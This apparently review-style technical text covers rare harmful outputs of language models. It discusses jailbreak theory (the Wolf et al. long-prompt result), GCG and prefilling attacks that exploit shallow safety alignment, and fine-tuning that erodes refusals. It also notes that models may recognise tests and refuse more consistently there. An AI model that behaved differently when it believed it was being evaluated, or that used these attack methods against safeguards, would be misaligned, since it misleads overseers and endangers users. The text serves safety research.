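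The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools or writing forbidden sexual content. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. OpenAI recorded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release but made those for the other models afterwards.

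OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour at that limit would still occur 5,000 times a day.

The two kinds of measurement can give very different results for the same model. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is a plainly harmful request, and the model answers such requests harmfully 1 time in 10,000. Harmful answers then make up 1 in 10 million of all replies, far too few for OpenAI's method to detect. Yet if every harmful request had that same 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, Angell and colleagues' test would find one for 63% of the requests. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for failures this rare.

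Simulated conversations are harder for a model to recognise as a test than traditional test sets are. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of the items in traditional test sets made mostly of synthetic examples. A list of blunt harmful requests may also look like a test. A model that classified it as one might refuse more consistently than it would with real users, so the test would underestimate the remaining risk.

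*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate the probability of rarer events without access to the model's own probabilities. The method starts with ordinary prompts from an artificial source, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts from them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage. If one in ten prompts passes at each of four stages, the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, although no stage required finding anything rarer than 1 in 10.

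Eshra and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they measured excessively long output. The procedure could in principle use a harm score instead, though the result would still depend on the artificial source of prompts. They warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

### From a small probability to a prompt that works

The measurements so far give the risk per answer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that even a small probability of harmful output also gives attackers an opening. They prove that, under certain assumptions, some sufficiently long prompt will make an undesired behaviour likely if that behaviour keeps any probability at all.

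Their first assumption is that the model behaves like two authors who share one pen. Before any text exists, a hidden draw picks the bad author with probability α and the good one otherwise, and the chosen author writes everything. The probability of any text is then

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

where P₋ is the bad author's distribution and P₊ the good one's. A scoring rule rates each sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and the bad author's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt.

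The second assumption, which Wolf and colleagues call distinguishability, is that the authors never come to write alike. However much text the bad author has already written, the KL divergence from its next sentence to the good author's must on average be greater than a fixed number β. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty in training.)

The theorem states that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and that its length in sentences need only be

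(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof follows what a reader would infer about the hidden author. After a prompt s, the odds that the bad author is writing are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

When the bad author writes the prompt, the second assumption implies that each sentence adds more than β on average to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s), so k sentences add more than βk on average. At least one possible prompt must add at least the average amount, and the theorem uses that prompt. Once P₋(s)/P₊(s) is large enough to outweigh the small α, the model continues almost exactly as the bad author would. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's score then differs from the bad author's by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). This difference is below ε when P₊(s)/P₋(s) is smaller than αε/4, and solving for the number of sentences gives the formula.

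Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad author much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. The table gives the number of sentences for ε = 0.1.

| Weight of the bad author (α) | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 in a million | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 24.4 | 4.9 |

Training that cuts α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion makes the required prompt only a little more than twice as long. The prompt could even get shorter if training also raises β. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a chat model after training with human feedback as before it. If β rose from 1 to 5 while α fell by that much, the required length would drop from 10.6 sentences to 4.9. They present this effect of training only as a conjecture.

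Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but they don't rule out an attack. Choosing the best of n replies adds log(n)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5. A fixed instruction to behave well adds an amount proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, each refusal is evidence that the good author is writing, so an attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

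Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. No one can isolate the undesirable component of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the opposite of a desired trait, such as agreeableness, and gave text written by the copy to the original. They used fitted values to predict that the original's behavior would change after about three sentences, and its replies did become disagreeable after a similar length. The experiment shows that text written in a character can lead a model to adopt that character. However, disagreeable conversation is very different from dangerous instructions, and a copy trained to be disagreeable may not resemble anything already in the original.

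### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem requires the model to contain a bad author with a fixed weight α above zero. People often summarise it as requiring only a nonzero probability of harmful output, but that isn't enough. Consider a model that writes each sentence with a 1 in 10,000 chance of it being harmful, whatever came before. The probability is never zero, but no prompt can raise it, and the theorem doesn't apply because the model contains no bad author. If the only scores are −1 and +1, a bad author would write harmful sentences more than half the time, so it would write ten in a row with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. The whole model does this with a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰, so α can be at most about 10⁻³⁷. For twenty in a row the limit is about 10⁻⁷⁴, and it keeps falling as the run gets longer, so no fixed α above zero works for every length.

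For the same reason, the rates that Angell and colleagues measured can't be used as α. Those rates are how often a model answers a given request harmfully, while α is the weight of a persistent source of bad behaviour before any prompt. But their rewording results show that real models differ greatly from the model with a constant rate. A harmless-looking change of wording can raise an output's probability from 1 in 8 million to 28%, so prompts can greatly change how likely rare outputs are, whether or not two hidden authors are the reason.

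Distinguishability could also fail. The bad author may eventually start to write like the good one, and further sentences would then do little to tell them apart. Wolf and colleagues say that a weaker assumption, in which the difference shrinks slowly, is enough, though the required prompt length may then depend on α differently. Models also accept only a limited amount of text, so a long enough prompt might not fit.

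The proof may also not apply to chat-trained models. It treats the prompt as evidence about who is writing, but a chat model sees markers that separate the user's words from its own. It can therefore learn to treat a hostile message as evidence about the user, not about how it should reply. Penalising harmful replies to hostile prompts teaches this directly, and the better that training works, the less the model resembles the fixed mixture of two authors that the proof assumes.

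Reward training with a KL penalty doesn't by itself eliminate harmful outputs, since its optimum leaves some probability on everything the reference model could produce. This result applies only to the model, so a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it could still block the harmful ones.

### The Waluigi effect

Wolf and colleagues drew partly on an informal argument, Cleo Nardo's 2023 LessWrong forum essay on the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to elicit, because a description of the first already contains most of a description of the second. Nardo also argued that the model can shift from the good character to the villain but not back, because a villain can pretend to be good, while a truly good character never does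 anything villainous. On this argument, a single bad reply proves that the model is playing the villain. Nardo concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would not solve the problem and would probably make it worse.

The one-way argument does not show that a model generating its own text drifts towards the villain on average. Suppose the villain starts with a weight of 1% and behaves well in 90% of its replies, while the good character always behaves well. Over ten replies, the villain behaves badly at least once in about 0.65% of conversations, and its weight there rises to 100%. In the rest, ten good replies lower its weight to about 0.35%. The average across all conversations is still exactly 1%. This holds for any mixture that generates its own text, because evidence for the villain in some conversations must balance evidence against it in the others. An attacker can raise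 the villain's average weight by supplying text that the mixture would seldom generate, which is why the theorem of Wolf and colleagues needs a prompt.

The claim about reinforcement learning is weaker still. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each reply given the text before it, but the claim assumes that it only changes how likely the model is to play each character it learned from human writing, not the characters themselves. If training includes conversations that have already gone wrong, it can reward the model for apologising and returning to good behaviour, so a bad reply need not be followed by more bad ones. How well this works depends on whether training reaches such conversations, which will be rare if the model seldom goes wrong.

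## Searching for rare harmful outputs in order to penalise them

On-policy training penalises harmful outputs that the model itself produces, so it slows down severely as those outputs become rare. Some researchers therefore train a second model to find harmful outputs that the first almost never produces.

### How an on-policy penalty slows down

The calculation is idealised. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, a harmful one with probability p and a harmless one. The reward is −1 for the harmful output and 0 for the other, there is no KL penalty, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, as if it could sample without limit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rate at which each logit then changes:

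probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is −p, so the harmful logit falls at the rate p(1 − p) and the harmless one rises at the same rate. The difference between them changes twice as fast. Softmax turns a small change in that difference into a change in p that is p(1 − p) times as large, which gives

dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)²

Here t is the total size of the steps taken, so ten steps of size 0.1 make one unit of time. When p is small, 1/p grows by about 2 per unit, and

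p ≈ 1/(2t + 1/p₀)

where p₀ is the starting probability.

If the developer already has a copy of the harmful output, they can lower its log-probability directly. The harmful logit then falls at the rate 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), because the model no longer has to produce the output before it is penalised. This gives dp/dt = −2p(1 − p)², so p decays roughly exponentially, with p ≈ p₀ exp(−2t).

| Fall in the harmful probability | Time, on-policy penalty | Time, penalty on a stored copy |
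|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 450 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 45,000 | 1.2 |

Rewarding the harmless output instead would not help, because the exact gradient is the same. Increasing the penalty from −1 to −100 makes on-policy training 100 times faster, but once the harmful output's probability has fallen by a factor of 100, training is as slow as it was at the start with a penalty of −1.

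Mei and colleagues prove that the 1/t pattern holds for any number of outputs, with a matching lower bound, so this method cannot converge at a faster rate. They also show that an entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but the resulting distribution still includes the harmful output. In the two-output case, a bonus weight of 0.1 leaves that output with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. For tasks with many successive choices, such as writing text token by token, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that the constant in the 1/t rate can be far worse.

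Real training differs from this calculation. Penalising one harmful output can make others less likely through the shared weights. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, but Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient is close to zero, under PPO as well, for a prompt whose replies nearly all get the same reward. According to the paper, such prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others in the batch. A prompt that draws one harmful reply in 10,000 is an example.

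### Batches with nothing to penalise

Exact gradients also hide a sampling problem. If p is 1 in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 samples contains no harmful output about 90% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905

In the two-output example, all the rewards in a batch with no harmful output are the same, so subtracting the average leaves the model unchanged. The model improves only on the tenth of batches that contain a harmful output, or on one batch in a hundred if harmful outputs occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000. With a real reward model, the other batches still change the model, but they teach it to favour some acceptable replies over others.

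GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the penalty about three times as strong in a group of eight with one harmful reply. But this doesn't make harmful replies appear in more groups, so the slowdown remains.

Training only on the worst outputs, as some risk-averse methods do, does not help much either, because training on the worst 0.01% requires generating 10,000 outputs for every one used. Storing old failures and penalising them repeatedly restores the exponential decay, but only for failures the developer has already seen. It also risks the collapse that gradient ascent on a fixed forget set caused.

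### How RePULSe works

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model, the proposal, to write low-scoring replies that the main model might still give. Their method, RePULSe, adds a penalty on these replies to ordinary reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the main model's weights move in the direction

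average over p of [(r(y) − b) ∇log p(y)] − α × average over u of [∇log p(y)]

The first term is REINFORCE, where r(y) is the reward for reply y and b is the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. In the second term, α sets the strength of the extra penalty, and u is the distribution that the proposal tries to match:

u(y) = p(y) exp(−c × r(y)) / Z

This resembles the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model in place of the reference model. A reply has a high probability under u if it scores badly and the main model is still fairly likely to give it. Because p changes during training, u does too. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a target based on the original model instead, but it worked less well.

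Each training step has five parts:

1. The proposal writes several replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each reply gets a weight of p(y) exp(−c × r(y)) / q(y), where q(y) is its probability under the proposal. The weights for one prompt are then rescaled to sum to one.
3. The weighted replies train the proposal to match u more closely.
4. The main model writes its own replies to the same prompts.
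5. One update rewards or penalises the main model's replies in the usual way and lowers the probability of the proposal's replies in proportion to their weights.

The weights serve the same purpose as in importance sampling for measurement, where Angell and colleagues also used a second model to produce harmful replies.

In the dog example, with a reward of −1 for *poison*, 0 for the rest and c at 10, *poison* makes up 1% of the main model's probability but 99.6% of u. Penalising a reply drawn from u changes the logit of each token v, on average, by

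−α × (u(v) − p(v))

At first this is nearly a full-strength penalty on *poison*, so its probability falls exponentially. When that probability reaches 1 in 10,000, *poison* still makes up 69% of u, but at 1 in a million it makes up only 2%, and the probability again falls slowly, as 1/t. A larger c delays this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with c between 5 and 30, on rewards that ranged over more than ten points. At c = 5, a reply that scores five points below the rest has its share of u multiplied by about 70 billion, so the limit hardly matters there.

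With a large c, however, a common but moderately bad reply may not receive the extra penalty, because a reply scoring −5 must be about 22,000 times as common as one scoring −7 to receive the same weight. The squeezing effect also remains, so *talk* again gains the most probability. Only the ordinary reward and any KL penalty counteract this.

### Choices that kept the search from failing

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal by minimising the forward KL divergence from u. This is the mode-covering direction, which suits a search for as many kinds of bad reply as possible. A proposal that concentrated on one kind would leave the others unpenalised.

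One standard way to minimise this divergence could leave the proposal stuck on a single reply. If the proposal happened to produce the same reply every time for a prompt, training made that reply still more likely. The researchers used a related loss with a second term that cancels the update in this situation.

For the main model they chose the plain log-probability penalty over unlikelihood, because unlikelihood has little effect on rare tokens. They had first tried applying REINFORCE to the proposal's replies, comparing each reply's score with the group's average. This failed badly because nearly all of the replies were bad, so the least bad ones scored above average and the main model learned to produce them.

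The final version has a similar but milder weakness. The weights for each prompt sum to one, so the full penalty applies even when none of the proposal's replies is bad. The researchers also tested a version that compared each reply with the main model's average reward, which should protect good replies. It performed about the same, so the weakness may matter little in practice.

### What the experiments found

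Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on three small models.

| | Two-token test | Smaller chat model | Larger chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | DistilGPT2 | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Source of the reward | Toxicity classifier | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest reply | 2 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Definition of a bad reply | Contains a listed word, usually a swear word | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
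| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Time for one run | Up to 30 minutes on one GPU | About 2 hours on one GPU | Just over 4 hours on four GPUs |

The two-token test used a single prompt, "This man is a", so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a bad reply. The results matched the idealised calculation. PPO and REINFORCE lowered this probability quickly but then little further, while RePULSe kept lowering it and finished much lower. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods.

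But the main model's typical replies at the end of training included "member member" and "contributor contributor". Probability had shifted to meaningless text that the toxicity classifier scored favourably, and this wasn't visible in the average reward. With a strong KL penalty, the replies became sensible and varied again, such as "good man" and "college professor". RePULSe still produced fewer bad replies than REINFORCE at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

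The chat models trained on 20,000 prompts, some harmless and some written to draw out harmful replies. The baselines were PPO, REINFORCE, a version of REINFORCE that makes low rewards much lower, and a version of RePULSe in which the main model acts as its own proposal. RePULSe needs a second set of replies at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe's main model received half as many updates as the others.

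On new prompts from the same sources, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad replies. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared where bad replies were already rare, and a simpler method did as well where they were more common. RePULSe also beat the version without a separate proposal, which supports the claim that the search itself helps.

The test could not measure failures as rare as the one-in-a-million case that motivated the work, because it used 500,000 replies in total from SmolLM and 50,000 from Llama for each setting of each method. A second measure averaged the return on the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's replies and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. The researchers chose these cut-offs to match their definition of a bad reply, which suggests that bad replies occurred at roughly those rates.

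The researchers also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps swapping them to make the model more likely to begin its reply with chosen harmful text. They used ten requests and sampled 1,000 replies to each. An attack counted as successful if any reply scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though on Llama it did so mainly when α was high.

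This is weak evidence that the models resist the attack itself. Ten requests is a very small sample, and the measure depends heavily on rare replies. If the chance of a bad reply to an attacked request falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the success rate falls from 63% to 10%, even if the added tokens multiply the risk by the same factor as before.

### What the search cannot reach

The weights can correct the proportions of the replies that the proposal produces, but they can't add a kind of reply that it never produces, so training doesn't apply the extra penalty to those missing replies. Zhao and colleagues expect bad replies to be harder to find when the original model is already well trained, because it then produces few low-scoring examples for training the proposal. The method may therefore work least well on carefully trained models, whose remaining harmful replies are the hardest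 to find in other ways.

Penalties can still make some replies rarer even when the search misses them. In a preliminary test on SmolLM without a proposal, lowering the reward for all replies that scored below −3 reduced replies scoring below −5 more than lowering the reward only for those below −5. The researchers suspect that penalties on the more common, mildly bad replies generalised to the worse ones.

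The reward model is a more serious limitation, because it is used to train both the proposal and the main model and to define which replies count as bad. If it gives a harmful reply a high score, that reply is neither penalised nor counted. The 20-token limit on replies adds to this problem, because neither the reward model nor the test can take account of what would have come next. After training, for example, SmolLM answered a question about stealing a friend's car by calling it fascinating and explaining that an AI has no personal experiences or emotions, "but", where the limit cut it off.

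The results also depended on how much the main model still had to learn. With weaker KL penalties, the baselines kept improving as they trained for longer. RePULSe could still beat baselines trained for two passes through the data, but it was far behind those trained for four, which used about as much computation as RePULSe. For a model that is still improving quickly, the extra computation RePULSe needs may be better used for ordinary training.

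The proposal is hazardous because it is trained to write harmful replies. Zhao and colleagues consider this a small risk with models of up to a billion parameters but warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search that needs no such model. It samples from the original model and, partway through, shifts more of its sampling to the unfinished replies that look most likely to lead to the rare event. The paper uses this method for measurement. Using it to choose replies to penalise would avoid the work and danger of training a proposal, but the search would have to be run again as the main model changed.

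### Searching for prompts instead

RePULSe searches for bad replies to a given list of prompts, and it was tested on new prompts of the same kinds. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can by itself greatly raise the risk of a harmful reply, so a low risk on the training prompts may not carry over to others. Adversarial training addresses this by having an attacker model write prompts that draw out harmful replies, while a defender model learns to answer them safely.

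Attacks also make harmful replies easier to sample. If an attack raises the chance of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the chance that a group of eight replies contains at least one rises from 0.08% to 57%. In the two-output calculation, the penalty then pushes the harmful logit down about 900 times as strongly.

*MAGIC* (2026) alternates between training the defender and training the attacker. While the attacker is frozen, the defender writes a group of replies to each attack, and training raises its safety reward. The attacker then trains against the improved defender. Half of the original requests are harmless, to preserve the defender's general ability. The defender still learns only from its own replies, so its training on a prompt slows down once it answers safely. Further progress depends on the attacker finding new prompts.

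Attackers can also end up repeating similar attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against several different defenders at once, because early runs with a single defender produced less varied attacks. This training made defenders more robust on held-out tests and scaled better than using fixed attackers, including ones that could query the defender and refine their attacks.

Researchers disagree about whether one model should be both attacker and defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single model for both. It stores the cases that the defender handled badly and returns most often to those that earned low rewards and have been replayed few times, so a failure doesn't drop out of training after one update. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for separate models. With shared weights, training the defender to be safe can also change the attacker,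 which may then refuse to write attacks at all. The paper also does not treat one side's loss as the other's gain, because the two goals are not exact opposites.

Training that lowers the risk on most prompts may lower it less on the riskiest one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tuned models so that developers could forecast their rare failures more accurately. In one version, on a set of prompts about passwords, the median risk fell by 14.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), but the highest risk, on the prompt an attacker would choose, fell by less.

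The two kinds of search can be combined. Zhao and colleagues point out that adversarial training has generally sampled replies from the defender, and that a learned proposal could also find harmful replies to the attacker's prompts. This would help most with attacks that rarely succeed, because the defender's own samples would usually be harmless.

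## What a model still holds after an output has been suppressed

As with unlearning, a text's low probability doesn't show whether the model lacks the text or has only learned not to produce it. The difference becomes visible when the context changes or someone trains the model further.

### Passwords learned from penalties

A penalty can even teach a model something new. Its gradient is a reward's gradient with the sign reversed, so it carries the same information about the text. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could use this information in another context. The concern was that developers who penalise a model's worst failures may be training it on secrets, such as leaked passwords or unpatched software bugs.

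Roger invented 2,560 passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26, and trained the small model Pythia-160M in three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". No password was repeated, so the best it could do was give each token a probability of 1/26.
2. DPO penalised the 2,560 passwords after "regular", with random passwords as the preferred answers. Each penalised password appeared 60 times, which was enough for the model to memorise it.
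3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the training from the first two phases continued.

The other 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared after "reverse", so the model had seen them only in examples that trained it not to write them. It still became slightly better than chance at guessing them after "reverse". At the best point in the third phase, the typical probability of each correct token was 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as under random guessing, but the probability is still only about 1 in 6 × 10²¹.

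The effect was consistent across eight runs but brief, appearing as a bump in the third phase. Choosing the best moment does not explain it, because new random passwords scored slightly below chance on the same measure.

The effect disappeared when either the layer freezing or the two prefixes were removed. In the second phase, Roger froze the second half of the network's layers. Otherwise, the model could have stored the passwords in its last layers, in a form that only lowered their probability. Freezing those layers forced it to store the passwords earlier, where later layers could learn to use them to make the passwords more or less likely. The prefixes indicated which of the two to do.

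This setup is very contrived. The third phase directly rewarded the model for writing 19 out of every 20 penalised passwords, and the effect appeared only in some Pythia models and only when the held-out share was below 25%. The experiment shows that a model can learn a text from penalties alone and then make it more likely in another context, but not that ordinary safety training leaks secrets.

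Roger also points out a simpler leak that needs no third phase. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can look for tokens that are suspiciously unlikely. If 25 of the 26 tokens each have a probability of about 4% and the other has almost none, that token is probably the next one in a penalised password.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests a related risk, that labelling a text as bad may not stop a model from learning its content. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning instead of penalties, training models on documents with clear notices saying they were false. The models could easily recognise the notices when asked, but still treated the claims as true after training. The notices weakened this effect only for egregiously false claims.

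### Toxic components that survived training

Most harmful text differs from Roger's passwords because the model has already learned to write it before safety training begins. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what happens to that ability inside GPT-2 medium, an old model with about 355 million parameters. (They are a different group from the one that studied the length of wrong mathematics answers.)

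Each of the model's neurons has a key vector and a value vector. The inner product of the key and the model's current internal state determines how strongly the neuron responds. The model multiplies the value vector by this response and adds the result to its internal state, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

To find neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not. They selected the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these vectors promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the model's final internal state lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

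Training with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic value vectors and the model's other weights barely changed, but the toxic neurons responded less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the internal state away from the toxic keys. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic components rather than removing them.

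They then multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten in the trained model. If DPO had lowered an inner product from 2 to 0.2, for example, this would return it to 2. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit. The toxic components still worked. But making them ten times as sensitive might also have made the original model more toxic, so the similar scores don't prove that the edit reversed DPO's effect.

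Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activations. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this change should have produced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different scoring tool than the one used above, so the GPT-2 figures don't match.

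| | Original model | Only the toxic neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, of which slightly more than half reduced toxicity and the others increased it. This result corrects the claim that DPO works mainly through a few toxic neurons. The value vectors were again almost identical before and after training, which supports the claim that the toxic components remain.

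Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring them back. Nearly unchanged weights don't prove this, because the many tiny changes that together altered the model's output could in principle have damaged an ability too.

### How a change to the first few tokens can hide the rest

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is a product:

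P(harmful reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Training can make a harmful reply less likely by lowering only the probability of its opening. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with an agreeable opening half the time, and then gives harmful instructions in 80% of those cases. The table compares two ways of making the harmful reply 500 times less likely.

| | Opening | Rest, given the opening | Whole harmful reply |
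|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Only the opening changed | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0008 |
| Both changed | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |

A test that counts harmful replies can't distinguish the models in the last two rows. But if a user writes the opening of the model's reply, the first of these models gives harmful instructions 80% of the time and the second only 4%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B resembled the model in the middle row. Using 330 harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers, the researchers measured how much each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

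Llama-2's chat version normally gave no harmful answers to the test requests. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Starting the base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned how refusals continue, so safety training needed to do little more than make it start a refusal.

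Sampling can also produce an unusual opening by chance, which may explain some of the rare harmful replies that appear when researchers ask the same question thousands of times.

One cause of this pattern is the choice of training examples. People who write model replies don't usually begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. On-policy training also rarely reaches the later part of a harmful answer once the model nearly always opens with a refusal.

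*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training has little effect on later tokens that earlier ones already make predictable. This matches the logit formula, where the push on a token is proportional to 1 − p. An opening word of a refusal with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while a later word with a probability of 0.98 gets 0.02. For the same reason, a penalty on a harmful reply at first has little effect on its predictable later words.

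*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that token-by-token training inherently weakens the learning signal at later positions. But Qi and colleagues changed the model's behavior at later positions with an ordinary token-by-token loss by using different training examples.

### Training that reaches further into a reply

Each of their examples contained a harmful request and a refusal. In half of them, the refusal came abruptly after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. The table shows how often different attacks produced harmful answers.

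| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This training is positive feedback because it makes a refusal more likely after a harmful opening. The training lowers the second factor in the product above, but the model may still have the harmful knowledge. Qi and colleagues note that further training on harmful data could still undo the effect.

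Training that includes penalties can also affect later tokens if the data contain complete harmful replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies was 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. The staged version was also less likely to continue a harmful reply when given its opening. But DPO can also lower the probability of unrelated text, so stronger suppression of particular replies doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge behind them.

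*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model make its safety decision before it replies, by writing an assessment and then a token that records the decision. Training changed the model's predictions mainly during the assessment and around the decision. After that, they gradually became similar to those of the model before this training. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new one. Training also made the reply itself harder to turn harmful, but the model could still write harmful text, and the decision controlled whether it did.

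A model may also keep a signal that its reply is harmful while it is still writing that reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then reads the model's internal state at those markers. A simple classifier could use that state to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and it became more accurate further into the reply. The signal was much weaker at the reply's ordinary words. A developer could use this method to stop a harmful reply partway through without removing the model's ability to write it.

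Suppressing an output with any of these methods is not evidence that the model has lost the underlying material. Unlearning methods are designed to remove it, but further training has often brought it back.

### How long safety behaviour lasts

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. As in the unlearning tests, harmless data can't teach the dangerous material, so if the model starts answering dangerous requests again, it must have kept most of the ability to do so.

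Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested whether some kinds of safe reply last longer than others. (They are a different group from those behind Targeted Negative Training and NPO.) They fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, with one of three kinds of reply to the harmful requests:

- fixed refusals from a short list
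- the usual replies of a related chat model
- explanations written for each request, which they got by asking the chat model to analyse why the request was harmful

They called the third kind NEST. For two of the chat models, they first had to weaken the model's own refusals so that it wouldn't answer with stock phrases. After this safety training, they fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after this fine-tuning.

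| Replies used in safety training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Chat model's usual replies | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
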